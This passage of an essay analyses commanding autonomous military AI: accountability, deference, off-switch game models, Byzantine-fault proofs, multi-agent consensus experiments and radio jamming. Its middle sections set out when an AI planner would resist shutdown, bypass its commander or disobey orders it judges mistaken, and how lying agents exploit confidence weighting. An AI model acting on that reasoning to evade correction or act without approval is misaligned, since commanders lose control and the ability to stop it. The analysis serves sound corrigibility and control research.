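How far this reply works depends on what the commander knew. Suppose a captain releases munitions over a valley to attack armoured vehicles, and one of the munitions dives on a tractor full of refugees. If she intended that, she committed a war crime, and whether the munition is an agent does not matter. If a test report had warned her that the munition confuses tractors with armour and she launched it anyway, she was reckless. Ohlin expects many cases like this and finds international criminal law inadequate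 for them, mostly because it has no equivalent of manslaughter. A prosecutor would have to treat her as a war criminal in the full sense or let her go. National law can do better. American military law, for example, includes both involuntary manslaughter and dereliction of duty. If the tests were thorough and the mistake was a freak accident, it is hard to name anything she did wrong.

In that last case, Sparrow is right that it would be unfair to imprison the commander, but she can be held answerable in other ways. Navies relieve captains of command when their ships run aground, even if the captains were asleep, and captains accept this as part of the job. List suggests strict liability, under which an owner or operator pays for the harm without proof of fault. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible themselves or if legal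 representatives have accepted responsibility in advance. An officer who takes command of such weapons on those terms has little reason to call it unfair when she loses her post. Holding the commander answerable can therefore close the gap for discipline and compensation, but it cannot make her criminally guilty if she was not at fault.

The reply also assumes that the commander had a real choice about what to field. Nichols's version is fair partly because he would give commanders control over their models, including the power to inspect and retrain them. An officer who is ordered to use a contractor's sealed system is much less responsible for what it does. The problem is worse when many units use copies of the same model. Nichols points out that a thousand agents may run on the same weights and fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. If munitions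 in forty units made the same mistake on the same morning, forty captains would each answer for a flaw that none of them could have found. It would make more sense to hold the officials who certified the model responsible.

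## What deference to a superior requires

It is fair to hold a captain responsible for a machine only if it follows her orders, including when its own assessment favors a different action. Deference means letting a superior's decision replace one's own in such cases. It is easily confused with two other things that look the same from outside.

### Compliance, agreement and deference

Suppose battalion headquarters orders a lieutenant to leave a ridge. If she had already decided to leave for her own reasons, she agrees with the order. If she thinks the ridge still matters but leaves because she was ordered to, she defers. A simple guided missile that breaks off when it receives an abort signal does neither. It complies mechanically, because it has no assessment of its own for the signal to override.

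A planner that has followed a thousand orders in exercises may have agreed with every one of them, so its record doesn't show whether it would follow an order it disagreed with. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defines a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the human's order, a measure that doesn't distinguish deference from agreement. To tell the two apart, testers have to find out what the planner would have done without the order. This is much easier with software than with a human officer, since testers can, for example, run the same scenario again and leave the order out.

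A lieutenant who defers to battalion headquarters can still tell it that she thinks it is making a mistake. Armies also expect her to refuse a plainly criminal order.

### Six conditions for an order to work

Deference is only part of what gets the platoon off the ridge. Following the seven o'clock order from the sender to the result gives six conditions:

1. Someone with authority over the platoon issued it.
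2. It reached the lieutenant in time.
3. She recognised it as genuine.
4. She understood it as the sender meant it.
5. She accepted it.
6. She and her platoon carried it out.

Any of these can fail while the other five hold. The order may arrive too late, at half past nine. The lieutenant may take a real order for an enemy trick, leave the wrong ridge, or decide that battalion is wrong and stay. She may try to leave but find the only path under fire. A perfectly deferential machine would accept the order but could still fail in the other five ways.

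Authority differs from the other requirements because an order without it can still move the platoon. If the battalion commander lost his post at midnight and nobody told the lieutenant, she will still leave the ridge when he orders it, though he no longer has the right to send her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction for states. People generally obey a de facto authority, largely because they think it has the right to rule, but whether it has that right is a separate matter. A machine therefore needs a current record of who holds which post, as well as a check on who sent a message, and it needs that record most when it is cut off from communications. David Kumashiro, a US Air Force general, made the same point about human fighters at a 2019 symposium on AI. C4ISRNET reported him saying that when they lose their connections, "those authorities need to be understood".

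In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They think control requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, decision and intervention, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subordinate goals that fit the higher ones. The six conditions cover much of this for a single order passing down the chain of command, but they leave out the reports back up that control also requires.

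### What 98 per cent reliability adds up to

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each condition holds 98 times in 100, and that the six are independent, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail. The order then works with probability

0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886,

or about 89 per cent. The original order about the ridge passed down three such levels, from brigade to platoon. They have eighteen conditions between them, and 0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.695, so the brigade commander gets what he wanted about 70 per cent of the time.

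Improving one condition helps little. A radio that never failed would raise the reliability of a single level from 88.6 to 90.4 per cent. To reach 95 per cent across three levels, every condition would have to hold about 99.7 per cent of the time. Second attempts help far more. If each commander always learns that an order has failed and has time to try again once, with the same odds as the first time, a single level works 98.7 per cent of the time and three levels together work 96 per cent. This is a good argument for spending money on reporting back up the chain of command.

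The problem with these figures is the assumption that delivery, understanding and recognition fail independently. A single attack can disrupt all three. An enemy who jams the radio net delays the order, breaks up the words that do get through, and blocks the exchange of codes by which the lieutenant would have checked who was calling.

Failures that happen together can make the average look better. Suppose an attack makes every condition fail on one day in fifty, and nothing fails on any other day. Each condition still holds 98 per cent of the time, and so does the full set, whether the order passes through one level or three. Depending on how the failures overlap, the six conditions at one level can all hold anywhere from 88 to 98 per cent of the time, and the eighteen across three levels anywhere from 64 to 98 per cent.

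But all the failures then happen on the day of the attack, probably in every platoon, and resending the order is useless while the jammer is on. If an attack cuts delivery, understanding and recognition to 50 per cent each and leaves the rest at 98, a single level of the chain works about 12 per cent of the time. Copies of one AI model, which tend to fail together, can produce the same clustering of failures without an enemy attack. An average from peacetime exercises is therefore a poor guide to whether orders will work in battle.

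### Orders in ordinary language

Operators used to give machines coordinates, menu choices or code, which left little room for misunderstanding, but language models accept orders in ordinary English. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone argues that using ordinary language is a step backwards for anything important. Programming languages give each expression one meaning and make the programmer spell everything out, whereas ordinary language evolved among people who were partly cooperating and partly competing, so it is full of ambiguity and leaves much of the message to context.

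In Freestone's everyday example, a user asks an AI agent for a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". The agent has to guess which Wednesday the user means, how close to seven is close enough, and whether it is allowed to guess. It then has to turn its guess into clicks on a website or a structured request to another program, which has no field for an approximate time.

The charge of the Light Brigade, which Freestone cites as a classic case of a vague order, shows the harm such guesses can do. At Balaclava in 1854, Lord Raglan ordered the British cavalry to stop the Russians carrying away "the guns". From his hill he could see them removing captured British guns from the nearby heights. Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, could not see those guns. Lucan reportedly asked which guns Raglan meant, and the officer who had brought the order waved an arm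 towards the end of the valley. The Light Brigade then charged the Russian battery there.

The order was clear enough to anyone standing next to Raglan. An AI planner would interpret "the guns" using its own sensors and map, so it could make Lucan's mistake even if its English were perfect. Orders also leave out some of what a commander means. Freestone quotes work by Schadd and colleagues on implicit intents, such as the wish to avoid casualties, which commanders rarely state because everyone with the same training already shares them.

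Armies have long worked around these problems with standard vocabulary, fixed formats for orders, and readback, in which the receiver repeats the message. Readback would not have saved the Light Brigade, since Lucan could have repeated the order perfectly. Back briefing is better, because the receiver explains in his own words what he is about to do. If Lucan had said "I will charge the battery at the end of the valley", he would have exposed the error. Freestone recommends back briefing as a minimum safeguard for AI systems that plan or schedule, but notes that it takes time and cannot ensure that the machine then does what it has described. Structured prompts also reduce ambiguity, but they sacrifice the flexibility that made language models attractive. Researchers have tried to design a formal "battle management language", but according to Freestone none yet serves both people and machines.

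Freestone would limit language models to low-stakes work such as summaries and translation, bar agents from issuing orders or connecting directly to command systems, and require a person to approve any output that leads to action outside the system. One reason is security, since a model that receives orders and documents through the same channel can mistake an enemy's text for an instruction.

The argument from ambiguity is too weak to support these conclusions. Freestone predicts that models will improve but that language will not. But how often an order is misread depends on the reader as well as the words, and a planner with the brigade's map, the last week's orders and the habit of asking questions will misread fewer of them. Freestone does not compare how often models and officers misread the same orders, and the complaint that agents are too unreliable for consumers applies to the systems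 of about 2025. Formal language can also fail. A program that encoded "hold this ridge from five until nine" without ambiguity would have left out the purpose, which the lieutenant needed once she found the ridge mined. Mission command needs ordinary language or something equally expressive. The recommendation to use back briefing is sound whichever side is right about the models.

### Why an uncertain machine would accept a refusal

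A machine may understand an order and still not accept it. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to avoid being stopped, even if nobody designed it to want to survive, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

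Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a machine whose own goal would give it a reason to accept correction. Their game has a robot and a human. The robot is considering one action, and its goal is to do whatever is best for the human. The human knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot has only probabilities. It moves first and has three options:

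- act at once, which yields whatever the action is worth
- switch itself off, which yields zero
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose an AI planner controls demolition charges on a second bridge, downstream from the one the column uses. If the brigade commander wants to keep the enemy from crossing, blowing up the bridge is worth +10. If he needs it for his own counter-attack, blowing it up is worth −20. The planner's orders do not settle which, and it puts the probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Its options are worth:

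- acting alone: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- stopping: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the better choice because the commander will approve the planner's proposal if he doesn't need the bridge and refuse it if he does. The planner has no reason to resist a refusal, since it learns from the refusal that he needs the bridge.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the human knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly, deferring is never worse than acting or stopping without asking, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage of deferring is the smaller of the expected gain the robot would forgo by stopping (6 here) and the expected loss it would risk by acting (0.4 × 20 = 8). That expected loss shrinks as the robot grows more confident that the action is good. A planner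 that is 99 per cent sure the commander wants the bridge gone gets 9.7 from acting and 9.9 from deferring, so it has very little reason to ask.

### When the answer arrives inverted

The game assumes that the human's answer gets through intact. The following extension is the present author's own illustration. Suppose the answer arrives inverted with probability *q*, so that a yes becomes a no and a no becomes a yes. When the commander wants the bridge gone, the planner now hears yes only with probability 1 − *q*. When he needs the bridge, it wrongly hears yes with probability *q*. Deferring is worth

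0.6 × 10 × (1 − *q*) + 0.4 × (−20) × *q* = 6 − 14*q*.

This falls to zero at *q* = 6/14, or about 0.43. Above that level, the planner does better by leaving the charges alone than by following the answers it receives. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a general formula for a human who sometimes chooses wrongly. It gives the same expression, because a robot cannot distinguish a wrong answer from a corrupted one.

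A threshold of 43 per cent sounds comfortable, but it depends heavily on how confident the planner was to begin with.

| Planner's probability that the commander wants the bridge gone | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring stops being best above | What the planner then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14*q* | *q* ≈ 0.43 | Stops |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 − 11*q* | *q* ≈ 0.18 | Blows up the bridge |
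| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*q* | *q* ≈ 0.02 | Blows up the bridge |

The last column matters more than the thresholds because it shows that when the channel is bad, a doubtful planner holds back but a confident one acts without asking. Neth (2025) had already found this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, using the example of a digital assistant that is 90 per cent sure its owner would like a certain hotel. Once the chance of a misleading answer passes about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better to book without asking. Neth adds that such a case exists for any error rate above zero if the machine is confident enough.

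Losing the answer altogether is less dangerous for the doubtful planner. If it treats silence as refusal and jamming blocks a fraction *j* of answers, deferring is worth 6(1 − *j*), which never falls below the value of stopping. The planner that is 90 per cent sure, however, would blow up the bridge without asking if jamming blocked more than about 22 per cent of answers.

Neth also distinguishes between learning from a signal and deferring to it. If the planner knew that the enemy inverted nine answers in ten, its best policy would be to do the opposite of whatever it heard, for a value of 4.6. It would then be learning from the commander's answers without obeying the orders it received. In practice it would not know *q*, and an enemy who could alter messages would choose which ones to alter.

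### Mistaken commanders and better-informed machines

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot and the human want the same outcome, that the decision comes up only once and that nothing is lost by waiting. The last assumption fits war poorly. If enemy tanks will reach the bridge before an answer arrives, the loss from waiting may exceed the 6 that deferring is worth.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were open about the assumption that the human chooses well. Their counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery alone, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose uncertainty about the action's worth *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that the advantage of deferring is

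Δ = *σ*² E[π′(*U*)] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action of value *U*, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her choices track that value. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot does better to defer when it is very unsure and the human is discerning. If the robot is certain, the first term is zero, and any chance that she will overrule it wrongly is a reason to bypass her.

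Milli and colleagues extended this to a robot that receives a series of orders and tries to infer from them what the human wants. They prove that the best such robot obeys every order only if the human never makes a mistake. If the human does make mistakes, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and in their simulations it gradually became less obedient until it followed only the orders that were right. That resembles an extreme form of mission command. But the result requires the robot to have a correct model of what the human cares about. When the model left out something that mattered to her, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now. The advice suits armies, because an officer's reasons for an order often include facts that the subordinate does not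 know.

Himmelreich (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion in *Humans Out of the Loop*. He argues that people who use decision-support systems mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so ignore the AI's advice just when it would help them most. He thinks they should commit in advance to deferring to the machine. If he is right about the errors, a commander's veto is least useful in the hard cases, where armies most want to keep it. But his argument concerns advice to a person who receives accurate information, and a commitment to follow the machine would be hard to justify when an enemy may be feeding it false data.

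A human who never errs may still know less than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has a program that will delete some files. Only the human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

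| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which program it has, so her best policy is to say yes only on the new system, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Both therefore do better when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same interests.

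Garber and colleagues also prove that an assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows, and can always defer if it knows nothing the human doesn't. They found cases in which the assistant defers less when the human is given more information, and a limited channel between the two can have the same effect. If the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. A commander therefore has a much better claim to the final say when a planning system can send him the full picture than when it can send only a yes-or-no question, and a battlefield link may carry little more than that.

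The remaining objection is that a machine may lose its reason to defer over time. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that a machine that is unsure of its goal could avoid shutdown, study people until it had learned all it could, and then pursue the goal directly. If it foresaw this, it might resist shutdown from the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, since in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. The objection matters most if the machine learns the wrong goal. Arbital accepts that a machine guaranteed to learn the right one would not need correcting, but nobody knows how to provide that guarantee. An AI planner that has watched a brigade for six months may be very confident about what its commander wants and still be wrong when his plans change.

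### Deferring to knowledge and deferring to rank

In all of these models, the machine defers because the human knows something useful. But soldiers defer to a superior because of that person's authority over them in the chain of command. A lieutenant therefore need not obey a captain from a neighbouring unit, even if that captain has a better plan.

Philosophers have argued about whether the two reasons can be joined. Joseph Raz held that we normally justify a person's authority over you by showing that you would better comply with the reasons that already apply to you if you treated that person's directives as binding. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, replied that this is the wrong kind of reason to establish authority. An investor may do better by following a shrewd friend's every tip, but that does not give the friend any right to command her. Darwall's point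 fits armies well, because they assign authority by appointment and expect superiors to keep it even when a subordinate turns out to be cleverer.

A planner built on the off-switch game would therefore have the wrong kind of deference for a chain of command. It would defer to a well-informed outsider as readily as to its commander, and it would stop deferring to the commander once it knew more than he did, which could happen quickly if it were connected to every sensor in the brigade. An army could instead train the planner to put a valid order ahead of its own estimate of what is best, regardless of who knows more. Milli and colleagues' results show that the planner would then follow some orders it had correctly judged to be mistakes. Armies already accept this drawback with human subordinates, partly because they can seldom tell in advance which confident subordinate is right.

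## Two proofs about lost messages and disloyal subordinates

The argument for spending money on reports back up the chain was based on the assumption that a commander always learns when an order has failed, but over an unreliable radio he may not. If he orders the platoon off the ridge and hears nothing, either the order never reached the lieutenant or her reply got lost, and he can't tell which. Computer scientists have studied such situations since the 1970s, and two of their results limit any chain of command, whether its members are people or machines. One is about loyal allies whose messages may get lost, and the other is about groups in which every message arrives but some members lie.

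### Two generals and a messenger

Two divisions of an army hold the hills on either side of a valley, with the enemy between them. If the divisions attack together they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have no plan yet. The first general wants to attack at dawn, and he can tell the second only by sending a messenger through the valley, where the enemy may catch him. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

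Suppose the messenger gets through. The second general now knows the plan, but the first won't attack because he doesn't know the message arrived. The second general sends the messenger back with a confirmation. If it arrives, the first general knows that the second has the plan, but the second doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. He knows the first won't attack without it, so he needs a confirmation of his confirmation, and so on.

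No exchange of messages, however clever, can let the generals attack and also guarantee that neither attacks alone. Suppose one could, and consider the case where they attack after the fewest delivered messages. The general who sent the last of those messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would still attack if the enemy caught that messenger and every later one. The other general would then have to attack without the last message, because the procedure never lets one attack alone. They would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message than the minimum, which is a contradiction. The only case this argument doesn't cover is an attack after no messages at all, but then the second general has never heard of the plan.

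The computer scientist Jim Gray formalised this problem in 1978. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) describes it as the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Giving both generals copies of the same AI model wouldn't help, because the proof holds whatever procedure they share.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explained that the generals lack common knowledge. Everyone in a group may know a fact without knowing that the others know it. The fact is common knowledge only when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

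The higher levels can change what people do. Halpern and Moses show this with a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Alice and Bob are both muddy, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew. He then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no the first time. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and said yes at once, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way. Without the announcement they could never have worked this out, because Alice didn't know that Bob knew there was any mud. Whispering the same fact to each child in secret would not have helped.

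Like the whisper, each message delivered between the generals adds at most one level of "he knows that I know", and a guaranteed joint attack requires every level. Halpern and Moses prove that whenever generals with a correct procedure attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that where any message may be lost, nothing becomes common knowledge that would not have become so if no messages had arrived. Together these results imply that generals who insist on a guarantee never attack, even if the guarantee is only that if one attacks, the other eventually will too.

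Reliable delivery alone is not enough for common knowledge either. If a message arrives at once or after exactly one second, and nobody can tell which, each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the generals never reach every level. A shared clock fixes this if the message carries the time it was sent and both sides know that delivery takes at most a second. Its contents are then common knowledge one second after that time.

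These results matter less for ordinary orders than they may seem to. When a commander tells one platoon to leave a ridge, the order only has to arrive. Common knowledge becomes necessary when acting alone is disastrous, as when two groups of drones must hit an air-defence site from both sides at the same moment.

### Repetition, deadlines and defaults

Halpern and Moses suspect that real generals can do without a guarantee. Suppose the first general decides to attack at dawn whatever happens and sends five messengers, each with a 30 per cent chance of capture. If the captures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of one per cent. He accepts this small risk of attacking alone, and can reduce it by sending more messengers. But an enemy who has found the path will catch all five, and *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the probability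 of losing a message is often hard to characterise in exactly the situations the puzzle represents.

George Varghese and Nancy Lynch found a method in the 1990s that doesn't depend on such estimates. The generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, *R*. Before the first round, one of them secretly picks a random number *k* between 1 and *R* and includes it in his messages. Each general also keeps a count. It stays at zero until he hears from the other, and after that it is one more than the highest count he knows the other has reached. After the last round, a general attacks only if he knows *k* and his count is at least *k*.

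The two counts never differ by more than one. To make one general attack alone, the enemy must cut the link when one count has reached *k* and the other has not. Since the enemy doesn't know *k*, the chance of guessing right is at most 1/*R*. Twenty rounds bring the risk down to 5 per cent and a hundred rounds to 1 per cent. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum proved in 2026 that no method can do better in the worst case, if the generals must attack whenever both are willing and every message gets through. The method fails if the enemy can read the messages, so it needs good encryption.

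The simplest remedy is for the generals to agree on a time and a default before they separate. If both have orders to attack at dawn on Tuesday, they need no messenger, because the plan is already common knowledge. But calling off the attack by messenger is then as hard as arranging it by messenger would have been. If the first general sees enemy reinforcements at midnight, no exchange of messages can guarantee that both divisions call off the attack. An army that expects to lose contact should therefore choose the default that does the least harm if a message changing it never arrives. The rules that drones follow when they lose their communications link are defaults of this kind.

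### A commander and lieutenants who may be traitors

The two generals trust each other, but *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) deals with groups whose members may lie. The US Army's research office and its missile-defence command helped fund the work, and one of the paper's examples is a missile-defence system in which several computers rely on the same radar. If a faulty radar gives the computers different readings, they may act on different pictures of the sky.

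In their version a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. Any of them may be a traitor, including the commander, and a traitor may send anything to anyone. The generals need a procedure that meets two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Assume that every message arrives intact, the receiver knows who sent it, and everyone can tell when an expected message is missing. Even then, a commander and two lieutenants cannot coordinate reliably if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because a loyal lieutenant has to obey a loyal commander. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and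 Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2, who is now loyal, truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has heard exactly what he heard before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his own order and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has received.

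| | Lieutenant 1 holds | Lieutenant 2 holds | Lieutenant 3 holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commander is loyal and orders an attack; Lieutenant 3 lies about it | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | (traitor) | Both loyal lieutenants attack |
| The commander is a traitor and sends attack, attack and retreat | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | attack, attack, retreat | All three attack |

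If the commander is loyal, the one liar is outvoted. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and hold the same three versions of the order, so they make the same choice whatever he sent. Loyal lieutenants treat a missing order as an order to retreat.

In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to withstand *m* traitors. Six generals, for example, can't withstand two. If they could, three generals could use the same procedure, with each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the procedure would solve the problem that three generals cannot solve. Lamport and colleagues also show that the group must be just as large even if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

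The procedure for larger groups repeats the relaying, so the number of messages grows quickly. Four generals need nine messages to withstand one traitor, seven need 156 to withstand two, and ten need 3,609 to withstand three. A broken link also counts toward the number of traitors a group can withstand, so a group of seven that has lost one link to jamming can be sure of withstanding only one traitor.

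### What signatures solve

The three generals fail because Lieutenant 1 can't tell who is lying about the commander's order. Suppose the commander signs his orders in a way that nobody can forge and everybody can check. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat, because he would need the commander's signature. The lieutenants show each other the orders they received, so if the commander signed both an order to attack and an order to retreat, they both see that he is a traitor. They then apply the same rule, such as retreating whenever orders conflict. With signatures, the procedure works for any number of generals and traitors.

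Lamport and colleagues note that signed messages still have to get through, so loyal generals must be able to reach one another without relying on traitors to relay them. To notice that a message is missing, a general needs a limit on delivery time and a clock roughly synchronized with the others. Keeping clocks synchronized when some generals are faulty is as hard as the original problem. Orders also need sequence numbers, or a traitor could resend an old signed order. How well armed forces can protect signatures in the field is a separate question, which comes up again with spoofing.

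A signature also doesn't show that the order is good. If a disloyal commander signs the same disastrous order for everybody, the loyal lieutenants will all carry it out, and both conditions will still hold. No procedure makes a disloyal lieutenant obey, either.

### Machines that share one set of weights

In these proofs, a loyal member is one that follows the procedure, and any other member counts as a traitor, whether it is broken, captured or malicious. This definition makes the results easy to apply to machines, but it also treats loyalty as fixed. A drone that stops following the procedure halfway through an operation counts as a traitor for the whole operation, so the number of traitors tolerated must include every unit that might do so before the end.

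The bigger difficulty is choosing *m*. Lamport and colleagues take this limit on traitors as given, and it is easy to defend when members fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten drones has a 2 per cent chance of being disloyal. Ten drones can withstand three traitors, and if their loyalties are independent, the chance of four or more is about 3 in 100,000. But if all ten run copies of one model and the flaw is in the weights, they are either all loyal or all disloyal, and the chance that all are disloyal is 2 per cent. The proof is still correct, but it provides no guarantee for a group with no loyal members.

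Copies that fail together may also all agree. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small language models that discuss whether a claim is true, and found that some models confidently agree on false claims. It warns designers not to treat agreement as a sign that the group is right. If ten drones all vote that a tractor is a tank, their vote may be little better evidence than one drone's judgment.

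An army could mix models instead. If any one model might be disloyal and messages are unsigned, the army needs at least four models. Twelve drones split evenly among three models would include four traitors if one model failed, and a group needs at least thirteen members to withstand four traitors. Adding drones wouldn't help, because the three models would still be in the same position as the three generals. Four models with three drones each would be enough. Signatures remove this requirement for passing on an order, but drones voting on what they see still need an honest majority.

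Agents built on different models are less exposed to a shared flaw than copies of one model, but they coordinate less well. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether language-model agents can coordinate with partners without arranging anything beforehand. Frontier models struggled even in very simple games, largely because they reasoned poorly about what their partner believed. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) summarises the result as good coordination between copies of one model and poor coordination across models.

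This difficulty is probably smaller for an army than for strangers, because an army can write the conventions down. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had agents write their strategy as a program and improve it through self-play. The agents got the best results so far on two benchmarks of cooperation with unknown partners. When given the conventions that human players use in the card game Hanabi, agents also played better than earlier methods with a bot they had not trained with. This is encouraging for mixed forces, but a card game has no enemy who tampers with the conventions.

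### Experiments with faulty agents

Unlike the generals, language models can judge what a message says as well as count votes, which might help them. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that groups of seven agents often coped with six faulty members, far beyond the classical limit of two. In one test on school mathematics, with every agent connected to every other, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 63 to 81 per cent after they exchanged answers.

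This doesn't refute the theorem. The traitors were weaker models, and if 63 per cent of the agents were right at the start, more than half of these traitors must have been right too. An agent can also check a sum for itself, while a lieutenant has no way to work out whether her commander said "attack".

Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, each agent reports its own confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, added one lying agent that always claimed complete confidence. On common-sense questions, with all seven agents connected, the share of right answers fell from 69 to 14 per cent. When each agent instead scored the answers it received and discarded the worst, the share stayed at about 70 per cent. This matters to armies because a disloyal machine has good reason to claim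 high confidence.

Other experiments come closer to the generals' problem because they have no right answer to find. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with, between 0 and 50. No agent had a stake in which number won. The first 600 runs included no traitors, yet only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement. Groups of four reached agreement 47 per cent of the time and groups of sixteen 33 per cent. For the better of the two models, just mentioning that traitors might be present cut success from 75 to 59 per cent. When Berdoz and colleagues added real traitors, the groups mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad value. In a battle, running out of time could be as harmful as a bad decision if troops are waiting for orders.

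Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with fifteen honest agents, which in theory can withstand up to seven traitors. With four traitors, the honest agents agreed in only two of ten runs. They then added a simple filter in ordinary code that sorts the proposals in each round and removes the six highest and six lowest before an agent sees them. With the filter, the honest agents agreed in all ten runs with four traitors, and did the same with two and with none. A defender therefore needs to know only an upper limit on the number of traitors, not the exact number.

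The models in these two number games had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the best models of late 2026 would probably agree more often. The repair would still be worth having, because an army can verify a few lines of sorting code much more easily than a model's judgment. However, the traitors in this experiment pushed towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler traitor could stay within the honest range. Battle plans also have no obvious order from lowest to highest, and Anand and Pappas leave agreement on plans to future work.

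## When jamming stops orders from arriving

An enemy can use jamming to cut a commander off from her drones without compromising any of them. A drone's receiver picks up the jammer's noise along with the operator's commands, and if the noise is strong enough, the electronics can't recover the commands.

### Why the nearer transmitter wins

Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. A simple transmitter's power spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so a receiver twice as far away gets a quarter as much. If an operator with power *P* is at distance *d* from the drone, and a jammer with power *P*′ is at distance *d*′, the drone receives noise and signal in the ratio

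(*P*′/*P*) × (*d*/*d*′)².

If an operator 10 km from a drone and a jammer 1 km from it transmit at equal power, the drone receives (10/1)² = 100 times as much power from the jammer as from the operator. The jammer could match the operator's signal with a hundredth of the operator's transmitting power.

The ratio gets worse as the drone approaches its target. If the jammer is at the target, 11 km from the operator, and the drone flies straight at it, the two signals are equal halfway there. At 10 km from the operator, the noise is 100 times stronger than her signal, and with 100 metres to go it is nearly 12,000 times stronger. So the operator tends to lose control just when she most needs to correct the aim or call off the attack. This calculation assumes a clear line to both transmitters. Hills and trees make things worse for her, because a drone that dives low usually loses its line of sight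 to the distant operator first.

The video coming back is harder to jam, because the jammer has to drown out the drone's signal at the operator's receiver, 11 km away. If the jammer and the drone transmit at equal power, the noise reaching her is about 0.83 times as strong as the drone's signal, which a well-designed digital link can tolerate. She may therefore be able to watch an attack that she can no longer stop or, in the terms of the White House memorandum, to monitor the drone but not correct it.

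### Ways around a jammer

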